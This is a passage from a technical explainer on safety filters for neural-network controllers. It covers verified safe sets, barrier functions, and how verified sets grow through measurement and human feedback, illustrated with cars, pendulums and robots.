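A system with a K-step guarantee may still be in a state at step K from which failure is unavoidable. For example, the car from the first section, 5 metres from a wall at 10 m/s and braking fully, passes a check of five 0.1-second steps but hits the wall in the sixth.

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee is clearly weaker than an invariant. If every run returned to the set of starting states after K steps, the guarantee would apply again for the next K steps, and so on indefinitely, but a drone flying to a goal does not return to its start. An additional proof would have to show that the drone can stay safe from wherever it is at step K, for example by hovering, and that proof would also need an invariant.

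## Running an unverified controller inside a verified set

Proving that a drone can stay safe by hovering is easier than proving that the network flying it is safe, because the proof only has to cover a simple hovering controller. A *safety filter*, also called a shield, lets engineers rely on the easier proof while the network does the flying. The filter sits between the network and the motors, and at each step it does the following:

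1. It reads the current state and the action that the network proposes.
2. It uses the model of the dynamics to predict the next state.
3. If that state is in the verified safe set, it passes the action on.
4. Otherwise it substitutes the action of a backup controller, for which engineers have proved that it never leaves the set.

*Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (Clement, Pierro and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof of safety by induction. Suppose the system is in the verified set now. If the filter passes the network's action, the next state is in the set because the filter has just checked it. If the filter substitutes the backup action, the next state is in the set because the backup controller is proven to keep the system there. The same argument applies at each later step, so the system stays in the set.

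The network does not appear in this argument, so it can be any size, and engineers can retrain it without redoing the proof. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) calls such a proof "policy-agnostic". The proof still depends on the backup controller, the set, the model and the state measurement, and the system has to start inside the set.

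In the doubling example, the controller u = −1.5x keeps x between −0.8 and 0.8, so it can serve as the backup for an unverified network. Suppose x = 0.6. If the network outputs −0.5, the next state would be 0.7, so the filter passes the action. If the network outputs 0, the next state would be 1.2, so the filter substitutes the backup's action, −0.9, and x moves to 0.3.

### Overriding late or correcting early

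Suppose the braking car is 12 metres from the wall, moving at 10 m/s, and can brake at up to 5 m/s², but its network commands it to coast. The car needs 10 metres to stop, so the margin h is 12 − 10 = 2 metres. A filter that checks only the next state, every tenth of a second, lets the car coast to 11 metres and then to 10. The margin is now zero, so the filter overrides the next command to coast and brakes at the full 5 m/s².

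A filter based on the barrier condition ḣ ≥ −γh intervenes earlier and more gently. With γ = 1 per second, it requires braking of at least 5 × (1 − 2/10) = 4 m/s² in this state.

If the network outputs a braking command of 4.5 m/s², the filter passes it unchanged. If the network outputs a command to coast, the filter raises the braking to 4 m/s², the smallest change that satisfies the condition. If the network keeps outputting the coast command, the required braking stays between 4 and about 4.4 m/s² for the next two seconds.

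*Safety with Agency* (Lidard et al., 2025) compared the two styles in a racing simulator with 83 human drivers, whose steering and pedal inputs took the place of the network's actions. Drivers reported more control, comfort and satisfaction with the gradual filter than with the one that overrode them at the last moment, and the gradual filter kept them at least as safe. However, a barrier filter generally protects a smaller set than the largest possible one.

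### Building a shield by imitating the network

A filter needs a backup controller with a safety proof. *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Magill and colleagues, 2019) shows how to derive one automatically from the network. In one example, a network with hidden layers of 240 and 200 neurons must keep a pendulum upright. The pendulum's state consists of its angle η and rate of rotation ω.

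They search for a program that multiplies η and ω by two fixed numbers and adds the results. The search starts with both numbers at zero and changes them at random. It moves towards values that make the program act like the network in simulation, with a large penalty for reaching a forbidden state. For the pendulum it found

action = −12.05η − 5.87ω,

which pushes against both the lean and the swing.

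A solver then looks for a polynomial barrier certificate for the program. If it finds none, the method tries again with a smaller region of starting states. The method then writes more programs for the states still uncovered, until every starting state lies in the invariant of some program. With a limit of 23 degrees on the pendulum's lean, this took three programs. Together they form the backup controller, and their combined invariants form the verified safe set.

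Zhu and colleagues tested shields on 15 simulated systems with 2 to 18 state variables, running each system 1,000 times for 5,000 steps per run. In seven systems, the network never failed and the shield never intervened. In the other eight, the network alone failed between 8 and 371 times, and the shield prevented every failure. The table shows a selection of the results.

| System | State variables | Failures without the shield | Overrides in 5 million decisions | Extra running time |
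|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data centre cooling | 3 | 0 | 0 | 4.7% |
| Pendulum, 23-degree limit | 2 | 60 | 65 | 9.7% |
| Pole balancing on a cart | 4 | 47 | 1,799 | 5.6% |
| Line of eight cars | 16 | 40 | 1,080 | 6.1% |
| Oscillator with filter | 18 | 371 | 93,703 | 21.3% |

Even for the oscillator, the shield overrode fewer than 2% of decisions. About a quarter of those overrides were unnecessary because the network's own action would have been safe.

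One could also discard the network and run only the verified program, but the system then takes longer to settle. The cart and pole took an average of 1,913 steps under the program alone and 681 under the shielded network.

The shield overrides the network more often when conditions differ from those in training. Zhu and colleagues made the pendulum 0.3 kg heavier and kept the old network, which then failed 77 times. They produced a new shield in under ten minutes, while training a network of that size took at least 25. The new shield prevented the failures by overriding the network 8,748 times. For a self-driving car with an additional obstacle to avoid, the new shield overrode the network 108,320 times.

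These results come from simulations, and the pendulum proof concerns a polynomial approximation of its dynamics.

### The effect on performance

Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) prove in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* that a filter need not make a controller worse at its task, although engineers often assume it does. They treat the filter as part of the environment in which the network learns. Every policy is safe in this environment because the filter replaces unsafe actions. Every safe policy performs exactly as it would without the filter, because the filter passes safe actions unchanged. The best policy with the filter is therefore as good as the best safe policy without it.

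The theorem has demanding conditions:

- The filter intervenes only when an action would leave the largest control-invariant set.
- Training always starts inside that set.
- The dynamics and rewards do not change over time, and the rewards are bounded.
- The same filter stays in place after training.

The result concerns what training reaches in the limit, not how long training takes. In tests with a simulated car, networks trained with approximate filters performed as well as or better than networks trained by two standard methods without filters.

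Removing the filter after training can make a controller much less reliable. In *CBF-RL* (2025), Yang, Werner and colleagues trained a network with a filter to steer a simulated robot past obstacles. The robot reached the goal in 98.8% of 1,000 test environments with the filter, but in only 38.7% without it. A network trained and tested without a filter succeeded in 51.4%. A likely reason for the drop is that the filter had corrected the first network's unsafe proposals during training, so the network never learned from their consequences. When Yang and colleagues also penalised the network during training for proposals that the filter had to correct, it succeeded in 92.7% of environments without the filter, though without the filter's guarantee.

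Adding a filter to a network that trained without one causes a different problem, because the filter can push the system into situations outside the network's training data. Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025), in *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, studied this with diffusion policies, networks that learn from human demonstrations and produce a sequence of actions by gradually refining random numbers. If a barrier filter pushes a robot arm sideways to avoid a person's hand, the arm may end up in a position that no demonstration covers, and the network may not recover.

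Their filter keeps the arm on its intended path and only changes its speed. Before each short stretch of movement, it checks whether the arm could complete the stretch and then stop before a person could reach it. The calculation assumes limits on the person's speed, on measurement errors and on how far the arm strays from its planned motion. If the check fails, the arm carries out the last stopping motion that passed. The network receives camera images and joint angles but no speeds, so slowing the arm does not give it unfamiliar inputs.

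Römer and colleagues tested the filter on a real arm that sorted blocks next to a person, took blocks from a moving hand and put a fork into a mouth (that of a printed face in the measured trials). The average success rate was 80% with the filter and 79% without it. They recorded safety violations in 56% of time steps without the filter and none with it. On the sorting task, a barrier filter succeeded only 43% of the time, compared with 80% for the path-keeping filter. Each check took 0.2 milliseconds.

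In the sorting task, the safety rule requires the arm to be stationary whenever contact is possible, so a person can still bump into it. In the other two tasks, the rule allows contact if the arm's energy is below a limit. The method suits obstacles that move away. If something stationary blocks the path, slowing down does not help, and Römer and colleagues leave replanning around it to future work.

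### Proved and approximate safe sets

The induction argument fails if the set the filter checks is not invariant. Many filters for larger systems rely on a learned Hamilton-Jacobi value function, which can label a state as safe even when failure from it is unavoidable. The racing filter of Oh and colleagues uses a learned value function because no equations were available for the simulator.

*When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) describes filters that learn their value function from a learned model of the world. If the model predicts a harmless outcome for a dangerous action, the value is too high and the filter intervenes too late.

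One remedy is to verify the learned function before using it. *Verifiable Safety Q-Filters via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Multiplicative Q-Networks* (2025) does this for four standard test systems. Clement and colleagues do it for five systems with two to six state variables, including a one-tenth-scale model racing car. In a realistic simulator, the car hit obstacles in all five runs with its ordinary controller and in four with the backup controller. With the filter, it completed all five runs without a collision, and the filter intervened in 58% of steps on average. A physical car with the same certificate drove around six obstacles on a track.

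These runs go beyond what the proof covers. The verified model treats the free space on each side of the car as constant, but obstacles change it, which may partly explain why the backup controller collided. The filter also brakes when the car leaves the verified set, a manoeuvre the proof does not include. The theorem also assumes that a neural network exactly models the car under backup control.

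Another remedy is to check the backup manoeuvre again at every step. In work by Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, the backup controller was learned and had not been proven safe. Their filter simulated each proposed action followed by the backup manoeuvre, and accepted the action only if the car came to a safe stop. No training run with this filter had any violations. A filter that relied on the learned value function alone allowed some, though fewer than the two methods without filters. The check works even if the learned controller is wrong in some states, provided the simulation is accurate.

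For controllers that work from camera images, researchers may have to settle for a statistical bound. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, used recorded examples to adjust filters so that each would accept a new unsafe action with at most 2% probability. The bound assumes that new unsafe actions resemble the recorded ones, but the recorded actions were random, whereas a planner chooses its actions. They compared three filters, each with a different encoder for compressing the camera image, on a task in which a planner steers a ball through a maze with a movable block.

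| Filter's encoder | Safe actions refused | Goals reached | Runs ending in contact with a wall | Runs ending in contact with the block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | none | 72% | 37% | 11% |
| The planner's own encoder | 30% | 39% | 1% | 3% |
| Planner's encoder, trained with safety labels too | 32% | 32% | 0% | 1% |
| Separate encoder for safety | 19% | 72% | 6% | 1% |

The planner's own encoder had discarded information about the block. Its filter still accepted under 2% of all unsafe actions, because most of them involved walls, but it accepted 15% of those that were unsafe because of the block. An average over all hazards can therefore hide a poor result for one of them.

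### Why a small verified set is intrusive

A filter can approve an action only if the next state is in its verified set, so it also blocks safe actions that lead to states nobody has proved safe. If the set contains only states in which the car is stationary, the filter never lets the car move. The theorem about optimal learning does not apply to such a filter, because the best safe policy may need to visit states outside the set.

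Simulating the backup manoeuvre for longer enlarges the set, as Kim, Menon and colleagues explain in *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026), a comparison of three methods. If a filter simulates one second of full braking and requires the car to stop by then, it can approve speeds of up to 5 m/s, however far away the wall is. With two seconds, it can approve up to 10 m/s. Kim and colleagues also point out that these filters judge an action by whether the backup manoeuvre would still work afterwards. If the backup manoeuvre is to brake in a straight line, the filter will brake even when the network is about to steer safely around an obstacle.

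Clement and colleagues measured how many safe states their verified sets leave out. They simulated the backup controller for 100 steps from random states and counted the states from which it stayed safe. The verified set contained about 97% of these for a pendulum, 62% for the racing car and 45% for a cart balancing a pole.

More flexible invariants can reduce overrides, but they can also increase running time and be harder to find. When Zhu and colleagues allowed polynomials of degree 8 instead of 4, overrides for a pendulum fell from 40,542 to 30,787. For the self-driving car, overrides fell by only 4%, while the extra running time rose from 7% to 27%. For the line of eight cars, the solver found no invariant of degree 8 within two hours.

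A filter can also make smaller corrections without a larger verified set. *Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go* (2026) describes a barrier filter that accounts for how much it will have to intervene later. In 100 collision-avoidance tests, this halved the average size of its corrections. A network estimates the future interventions, but the filter keeps the original barrier conditions, so a bad estimate does not make it unsafe.

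Such a filter still cannot approve a state outside the verified set. In the earlier example, brake tests raised the guaranteed braking from 2.5 to 4 m/s². With 10 metres of clear road ahead, this increases the highest speed the filter can approve from about 7.1 to 8.9 m/s, without any change to the network.

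## Enlarging the verified set without losing the proof

The brake tests enlarged the car's verified set by ruling out the possibility that its brakes were weak. Before the tests, the brakes might have delivered any deceleration from 2.5 m/s² upwards, so a state counted as verified only if the car could stop from it while braking at only 2.5 m/s². In general, a permitted state may join the verified set if some action leads from it into the set already verified under every *model*, meaning every behaviour that the data still allow.

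To prove that the enlarged set is safe, let S be the verified set and let T be S together with the new states. From every state in S, some action keeps the system in S, and therefore in T, under every remaining model. From every new state, the action that the rule requires also leads into S. So from every state in T, some action keeps the system in T. All the states in T are also permitted, so T is a verified safe set, and another round of growth can start from it.

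New data only remove models from the set of candidates. An action that is safe under every model in the set is also safe under those that remain, so a measurement cannot invalidate an earlier proof. This holds only while the set includes the system's true behaviour. If a wrong assumption excludes it, no later proof guarantees that the real system is safe.

### Three rounds of growth on a grid

This example reuses the simplified car on the grid, which is d squares from the wall. In each step it moves v squares and then changes its speed by at most 1. There may be ice on the square at d = 3, and a car arriving on ice cannot slow down in that step. The two models are "ice" and "no ice", and the verified set grows from the seven stationary states.

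1. The first round adds five states with v = 1. From d = 2, for example, the car moves to d = 1 and stops. The state d = 4, v = 1 has to wait, because the car would arrive on the suspect square and might still be moving.
2. The second round adds d = 4, v = 1. Without ice, the car stops at d = 3. With ice, it is at d = 3, v = 1, which joined in the first round. This round also adds d = 3, v = 2 and d = 4, v = 2.
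3. The third round adds d = 5, v = 2 and d = 6, v = 2.

A fourth round adds no states. From d = 6, v = 3, the car would reach d = 3, and if there is ice, it would still be moving at v = 3 and could not stop before the wall. The table shows the round in which each state enters the verified set.

| Speed | d = 0 | d = 1 | d = 2 | d = 3 | d = 4 | d = 5 | d = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | start | start | start | start | start | start | start |
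| 1 | never | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | never | never | never | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | never | never | never | never | never | never | only without ice |

The car can test for ice without risk. It drives to d = 4 at speed 1 and brakes. If it stops at d = 3, there is no ice; if it is still moving, there is. Both outcomes are in the verified set. If the car stops, only the "no ice" model remains, so d = 6, v = 3 can join the verified set. Safe experiments generally have possible results that all lie in the verified set but differ from model to model.

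### Three sources of growth

Ruling out the ice enlarges the verified set through better knowledge of the dynamics. The set can also grow because someone finds a less conservative proof about the same machine, or because people accept more states than the specification permitted. When drivers say half a metre from the wall is close enough to park, the permitted set grows, but the newly permitted states still have to pass the growth rule.

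A sound checker rejects a faulty proof, but it cannot detect a faulty measurement, because it takes the model as given. It also cannot detect a mistake about what people find acceptable, because it has no information about that.

### Growth from a better proof

#### Joining two verified sets

An engineer may have two verified sets for the same car, one from a proof about braking and one from a proof about swerving. Their union is control-invariant if the controller may switch between manoeuvres, because every state in the union lies in at least one of the sets, and that set's safe action keeps the car in that set and therefore in the union.

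The overlap of two control-invariant sets need not be control-invariant. Suppose a car approaches a pillar, and one set covers passing on the left and the other passing on the right. Shortly before the pillar the car may be in both sets, but swerving left leaves one set and swerving right leaves the other. Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Stochastic Explorer*, meet this problem with a robot that pushes between bottles without tipping any too far. They compute a safe set for each bottle and keep the robot in the overlap. They acknowledge that this gives up the guarantee of a safe way back, since the overlap may leave out states the robot needs to return.

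In continuous time, switching needs an additional rule, because a controller could otherwise switch back and forth infinitely often within a moment. Jiang and Clark (2026), in *Verification Framework for the Union of Control Barrier Functions*, let the controller abandon a barrier function h only when h has fallen to a low threshold and another function is above a higher one. If h changes by at most K per unit of distance and the system moves at a speed of at most D, the time between switches is at least

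(high threshold − low threshold) / (K × D).

The test case was a point that moves in a plane at up to 1 unit per second in each direction and has to avoid a square obstacle standing on one corner. K and D are both about 1.4 here, so thresholds of 0.1 and 0.3 would leave at least a tenth of a second between switches. Four linear functions, one for each side of the obstacle, covered nearly all the free space and took 0.16 seconds to verify. A single polynomial of degree four covered less and took 197 seconds.

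Jiang and Clark give a second switching rule, under which a function may lack a safe action in part of its own set as long as another function supplies one there. This rule can verify unions that the threshold rule cannot, but its checker must examine each way the sets overlap, and N functions can produce up to 2ᴺ − 1 of these. In another example, with three overlapping discs, the check took 463 seconds under this rule, compared with 1.1 seconds under the threshold rule.

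#### Improving a valid barrier function

Strong, Bridgeman and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Control Barrier Functions with Deterministic Safety Guarantees*, enlarge the set of a single barrier function. They have no equations for the machine, only samples that each consist of a state, an action and the next state, and a known Lipschitz bound K on the dynamics. They divide the state space into triangles with sampled states at the corners, and look for a function W that is linear on each triangle and is zero or less on the safe set. At every corner x, a sampled action must achieve

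W(next state) − γW(x) + bKc < 0.

Here γ is a non-negative number chosen for each triangle, b is the steepest slope of W, and c is the size of the triangle. The term bKc is an extra margin that accounts for the unsampled states inside the triangle. With b = 1, K = 2 and triangles 0.05 across, this margin is 0.1, and halving c would halve it.

The search has two stages. The first allows violations of the condition and reduces them until none are left. W is then a valid barrier function, though its safe set may be small or even empty. The second stage enforces the condition strictly and lowers the positive values of W, so that W is zero or below at more states. Every intermediate result from then on is valid, so an engineer can stop at any time. A later set does not necessarily contain an earlier one, but the engineer can keep both by the union argument.

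In one example, the resulting set was larger than the best one from a standard Lyapunov function that uses the equations. In another, it came close to the largest control-invariant set. Both systems had two state variables. Dividing the space into triangles (or their higher-dimensional equivalents) becomes difficult beyond about six variables, though Strong and colleagues cite recent methods that reach 17. The extra margin also excludes some sets entirely. The method could not find the car's stopping-distance set, because a car on the edge of that set stays exactly on the edge when it brakes fully.

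### Growth from measurements

A brake test must itself be safe. If a car's brakes are known to deliver at least 2.5 m/s², the car must be at least 20 metres from the wall when travelling at 10 m/s. Suppose it brakes fully from that speed at a distance of 30 metres. The test is safe whatever its result, because even brakes that deliver only 2.5 m/s² would stop the car in time. If the car stops after 11.9 metres, measured to within half a metre, it needed at most 12.4 metres, so the brakes delivered at least 100/(2 × 12.4), or 4.03 m/s². Using 4 m/s² as the new lower bound reduces the required distance from 20 metres to 12.5.

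The result applies to the stretch of road where the car braked. To use it elsewhere, an engineer needs a model that generalises from measured states to unmeasured ones and estimates how large its error might be.

A *Gaussian process* is a statistical model that does this. For every input, it gives a best estimate μ and a standard deviation σ, which is small near the measurements and grows with distance from them. How quickly σ grows depends on the *kernel*, a formula the engineer chooses to describe how strongly the values at two inputs are related.

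Berkenkamp and colleagues model the difference between an approximate model of a machine and its true dynamics with a Gaussian process. They assume that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true next state lies within βσ of the estimate for all states, actions and stages of learning simultaneously. Here β is a scale factor, and the engineer chooses the risk δ.

#### The decrease test

A Lyapunov function L certifies a region if L falls at every step from every state in it. When the next state is uncertain, so is the next value of L, but it is at most

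L(μ) + K_L βσ,

where K_L is the Lipschitz bound of L. A computer cannot test infinitely many states, so Berkenkamp and colleagues test a grid on which every state is within a distance τ of a grid point. At each grid point x in the region, this upper bound has to be below

L(x) − Kτ, with K = K_L K_f (K_π + 1) + K_L.

K_f and K_π are Lipschitz bounds for the dynamics and the controller. K limits how much the change in L can differ between neighbouring states, so a large enough decrease at the grid points guarantees some decrease everywhere between them.

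We can apply the test to the doubling example, where the next state is 2x + u and u is −1.5x limited to ±1. Suppose the estimates happen to be right but βσ is 0.1, and let L be |x|. Then K_L = 1, K_f = 2 and K_π = 1.5, so K = 6. With grid points 0.02 apart, τ is 0.01 and L has to fall by more than 0.06.

| Grid point x | Estimated next state | Upper bound on L | Must be below | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
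| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.74 | passes |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.84 | fails |

The test passes up to about 0.84, while the true limit is 1. If further measurements reduce βσ to 0.02, the region extends to about 0.92, and a grid ten times finer then extends it to about 0.97.

The test also fails close to the target, below about 0.32 in the first case, because the decrease there is smaller than the uncertainty. Berkenkamp and colleagues therefore require an initial controller already known to be stable on a small set around the target, and exempt that set from the test.

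#### Choosing what to measure

While it explores, the system may take any action whose worst possible result is still in the region. With a region up to 0.84 and βσ = 0.1, a system at x = 0.3 may take any action between −1 and 0.14, so it can coast or even push slightly outwards. The current controller can bring it back afterwards. The procedure repeats four steps:

1. Find a controller and the largest region for which it passes the decrease test.
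2. List the pairs of state and action whose worst possible result stays in that region.
3. Go to the pair with the widest confidence interval, with the current controller as a backup, and measure the next state.
4. Update the Gaussian process.

The theoretical version intersects each new confidence interval with the earlier ones, so a pair that has passed the test never fails it later.

Berkenkamp and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every region found in this way lies inside the true region of attraction and no measurement takes the system out of it. They also compare the method with an ideal explorer that starts from the same set and can learn the next value of L to within ε wherever it can safely go. They prove that, after a finite number of measurements, the method has found at least as many safe pairs as this explorer would. The number of measurements required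 grows with the size of the grid and at least quadruples when ε is halved.

The thoroughness result assumes a known limit on how complicated the unknown part of the dynamics can be, and that the system can reach any state in the region where a measurement is needed. The result is also relative to the chosen Lyapunov function, so the verified set still leaves out safe states if that function has an unsuitable shape.

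#### The pendulum experiment

Berkenkamp and colleagues tested a practical version on a simulated pendulum, kept upright by a motor too weak to prevent a fall beyond a certain angle. The approximate model assumed too small a mass and no friction, so the initial controller pushed too weakly and was stable only in a small region. The learned controller was a neural network with two hidden layers of 32 neurons. After 50 measurements, the verified region had grown but still lay inside the true stable region, and the pendulum had never fallen.

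Finding the controller with the largest region is computationally infeasible, so the program first improved the network's performance and then calculated the region for the improved network. This keeps the safety guarantee but not the guarantee of thorough exploration. Berkenkamp and colleagues also set β to 2 because they considered its theoretical value too conservative. If errors are normally distributed, two standard deviations cover about 95% of cases at a single state, but the region is safe only if the bounds hold at all its states together. The experiment shows that the method can work on a machine with two state variables, but the theorem's guarantee does not cover the experiment.

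### Exploring without resets and on slippery ground

Steering precisely to a chosen state requires knowing the dynamics, which the system is still learning. Many earlier methods also return the machine to its starting point between trials. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that needs neither precise steering nor resets. Its plan must obey the constraints and end in a known safe set under every model consistent with the data, and must pass through a state with large uncertainty under at least one of those models. The machine then either follows the predicted path and takes a useful measurement at that state, or strays from the path and reveals where the model was wrong.

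Prajapat and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the machine stays safe throughout and learns enough in finite time to verify every safe plan that keeps a margin ε from the constraints and is connected to the plans already known, allowing for a short extra time to get into position. Random disturbances set a lower limit on ε. The team demonstrates the method on car racing and on drone flight with aerodynamic effects.

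Shinde and colleagues study a different unknown. Their robot knows how it moves, including how it may slip, but not which places are dangerous. It measures a hazard value, such as the steepness of a crater, at the places it visits, and a Gaussian process estimates the value elsewhere. A new state has to pass three tests:

- *Immediate safety*: the upper bound on its hazard value is below the limit.
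- *Safe return*: the robot can get back to the old set with certainty, however it slips, without entering a state that fails the first test.
- *Safe arrival*: the robot can travel there from the old set, and everywhere it might land on the way passes the first two tests.

Suppose a rover moves along a row of squares, normally one at a time, but square 3 is slippery, so the rover may slide two squares when it drives forward from there. Squares 1 to 3 are verified, and squares 4 and 5 have low hazard values. If the rover can drive back from both, both can join the verified set. If square 5 is a hollow that the rover cannot climb out of, it fails the return test. Square 4 then fails the arrival test, even though it is harmless and the rover could drive back from it, because the rover can reach it only from square 3 and may slide into the hollow instead.

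The robot also keeps an optimistic set of states that might still be safe. It measures at uncertain verified states near the optimistic ones that lie towards its goal, so it does not spend time mapping areas it does not need.

For continuous state spaces, Shinde and colleagues drop the return test because it requires too much computation. Without it, a rover that can stand still may get stuck but stays out of danger. A fast car would need the test, because a crash can be unavoidable even from a state with a low hazard value. When no new state qualifies, their method can lower β, which admits more states but weakens the guarantee.

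### Shrinking the set from outside

Amine and colleagues' algorithm FAIL approaches the largest safe set from the opposite direction. It starts with every state-action pair permitted and deletes pairs after each failure, so the result also specifies which actions are safe in each state.

In the test system, each step adds the speed to the position and the action to the speed. The position has to stay between −15 and 15, the speed between −10 and 10, and the action between −5 and 5. Suppose a run ends with a position above 15. FAIL is not given the dynamics, only the assumption that the next position is a fixed weighted sum of the present position, speed and action. Three independent observations without noise are enough to solve for the weights, which are 1, 1 and 0. The limit on the next position therefore becomes a limit on the present state, position + speed ≤ 15, and FAIL deletes all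 pairs that break it. Six failed runs were enough to find all eight missing limits, and the final set matched the exact one.

The method assumes that failures are permitted, that somebody resets the system after each one, and that the dynamics are linear and free of noise. Amine and colleagues note that the same data could identify the dynamics. In this example, three independent steps, which can be harmless, determine the dynamics completely. The textbook recursion then computes the set in about a quarter of a second without any failures. Learning from failures makes more sense in a simulator, where a crash does no damage.

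A verified set that grows from the inside is safe at every stage, but its growth may never show how many safe states it still leaves out. An outer set computed with a simulator could help by showing which states can't be made safe and so aren't worth approaching.

### Updating the model and its proof together

A measurement sometimes changes the model, and the old proof may not apply to the new model. Researchers call a change a *verification-preserving model update* if it comes with a way to turn the old proof into a proof for the new model.

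The simplest way to enlarge the verified set is to write the proof with a symbol in place of a number. The stopping-distance proof works for every positive b, so replacing 2.5 with 4 requires only evidence that the brakes deliver 4. If engineers discover that the road slopes, they have to add a term to the dynamics that the flat-road proof does not cover. To prepare for such discoveries, they can include an unknown loss of braking in the original proof, as in the earlier slope example. They can also prove safety separately for several models, let the controller take only actions that are safe under all of them, and drop a model when observations contradict it.

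The machine may be moving when the update takes effect, so its current state has to be in the new set. This is always true if the measurement only removes models, because the new set then contains the old one. If conditions get worse, however, the current state may fall outside the new set. Suppose the car, relying on its brake test, is 15 metres from the wall and driving at 10 m/s when sudden rain reduces its braking to 3 m/s². It now needs 16.7 metres to stop, so it hits the wall at about 3 m/s, even though the proof was correct for dry brakes. To prevent this, engineers can keep a wet-brake model on the list whenever rain is possible, or make sure that the car detects rain early enough to slow down while its brakes still work well.

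### What growth depends on

#### A useful starting set

A car's stationary states are an obvious starting set, but an aircraft in flight has no such states. Berkenkamp and colleagues use the approximate model to design the initial controller, reasoning that most models are accurate near the target state.

The starting set must also allow experiments. If every square of the grid might be icy, no moving state can join the verified set, because the car could never slow down if every square were icy. The set then contains only the seven stationary states, and a stationary car learns nothing about ice. Someone has to get that information another way, for example by testing the surface on foot.

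#### Calibrated uncertainty

In *Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning*, Tonini, Rastegarpour and colleagues (2026) checked whether 95% intervals contained the true value 95% of the time as a verified set grew on a simulated system with two state variables.

| Round | Measurements | Grid states in the verified set | Test points inside the 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
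| 1 | 100 | 3,993 | 37% |
| 2 | 400 | 3,867 | 37% |
| 4 | 1,000 | 4,958 | 100% |
| 11 | 3,100 | 5,217 | 100% |
| 12 | 3,400 | 5,098 | 100% |

The verified set grew by 27.7% overall, and the system never violated a constraint. In the first three rounds, however, the 95% intervals were far too narrow, so the lack of violations in those rounds is only weak evidence for the guarantee. The safety calculation used somewhat wider intervals, but Tonini and colleagues warn that certificates may be unreliable when coverage is this low.

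Coverage depends heavily on the choice of kernel. In a separate comparison on the same system, intervals from a widely used smooth kernel covered only 34% of the test points. A kernel with the same quadratic form as the unknown part of the dynamics covered all of them, but engineers rarely know that form in advance. For one tank in a simulated water plant, coverage ranged from 54% to 99.9% across kernels.

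Tonini and colleagues recommend checking the intervals on data the model has not seen and widening them until they cover 95% of it. This corrects the average coverage over the test data, but the decision to add a state depends on the bounds at the edge of the set, where there is little data to check them against.

The table also shows the set shrinking slightly in some rounds. Berkenkamp and colleagues prevent this by intersecting each confidence interval with the earlier ones, which is justified if the early intervals were right. The intervals in the first rounds here were so poor that intersecting them would make their errors permanent. It seems reasonable to accept occasional shrinkage so that those errors can be corrected.

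#### Smooth dynamics

Lipschitz bounds and most kernels assume that nearby states behave similarly. This assumption can fail at the edge of a patch of ice, where the available braking can drop from 5 m/s² to 1 m/s² within a few centimetres and measurements on the dry side don't show the drop. Strong and colleagues point to methods that estimate a Lipschitz bound from data. But the steepest change in the samples is only a lower limit on the true bound, so an engineer has to add a margin based on knowledge of the machine and the road.

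#### Regions that cannot be reached safely

Some safe states stay out of reach however long the machine explores. Prajapat and colleagues restrict their guarantee to connected plans because finding the others would mean trying plans that might be unsafe. Suppose a drone has explored one room, and the only way into the next is a narrow corridor whose air currents it cannot measure from outside. If the strongest draught consistent with the data would push the drone into a wall, it must stay out, even if the air in the corridor is still. An engineer could carry the drone into the second room and verify a separate starting set there. The union of the two sets would be control-invariant, but the drone would still have no verified way to fly from one room to the other.

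## Learning from people which states are acceptable

Engineers can measure how quickly a car stops by testing its brakes, but they have to ask its passengers how close to a wall is too close. The passengers' answers change the specification, and therefore which states are permitted, without changing the model of the brakes.

Suppose a passenger wants the car to always stay at least m metres from the wall. The engineer knows only that m is at most 3. If the brakes slow the car at 5 m/s², the verified safe set for a given m is d ≥ m + v²/10, the margin plus the stopping distance.

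A cautious engineer starts with a margin of m = 3 metres, so at 10 m/s the car must be at least 13 metres from the wall. The passenger then parks the car by hand 1.5 metres from the wall and approves that distance. This rules out every margin above 1.5 metres, and the required distance at 10 m/s falls to 11.5 metres. Every state in the old safe set is also in the new one, so the update is safe whatever the car is doing at the time.

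Another engineer starts with m = 1.5 because most passengers seem happy with it. The car brakes fully from 10 m/s at a distance of 11.5 metres, and 2 metres from the wall the passenger says it is too close. The margin must therefore be more than 2 metres, and the car is already outside the new set. It is still moving at about 2.2 m/s and cannot brake any harder, so it stops 1.5 metres from the wall.

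Each possible value of m is a hypothesis, and the pessimistic set contains the states that are safe under every hypothesis still consistent with the feedback. Feedback removes hypotheses, as measurements removed models in the previous section, so a complaint does not shrink the pessimistic set. If the cautious engineer points to a mark 2 metres from the wall and the passenger says it is too close, m must lie between 2 and 3 metres, but the worst case is still 3. A complaint shrinks the set only if the controller was relying on a less cautious guess, or if the complaint contradicts the assumed range, as one at 3.5 metres would.

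The old proof also remains valid after an approval. The dynamics have not changed, so the old set is still control-invariant, and it still lies within the permitted states. The growth rule from the previous section can then add new states to the set.

The computation has the same asymmetry. On the grid used earlier, the car's 18 safe states are those with d ≥ v(v + 1)/2. Suppose a passenger complains that d = 0 is too close. The state d = 0, v = 0 is deleted immediately. The deletion algorithm then removes d = 1, v = 1 in its first round, d = 3, v = 2 in its second and d = 6, v = 3 in its third, because each of these leads at best to the state deleted before it. Until the third round ends, the set contains a state from which the car will inevitably reach d = 0.

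If the passenger withdraws the complaint, the four states rejoin the set in the same order, and the set is safe after every round because it grows outward from states already known to be safe. A controller can therefore use a partly computed set after an approval, but after a complaint it has to wait for the final result.

### Corrections that give only a direction

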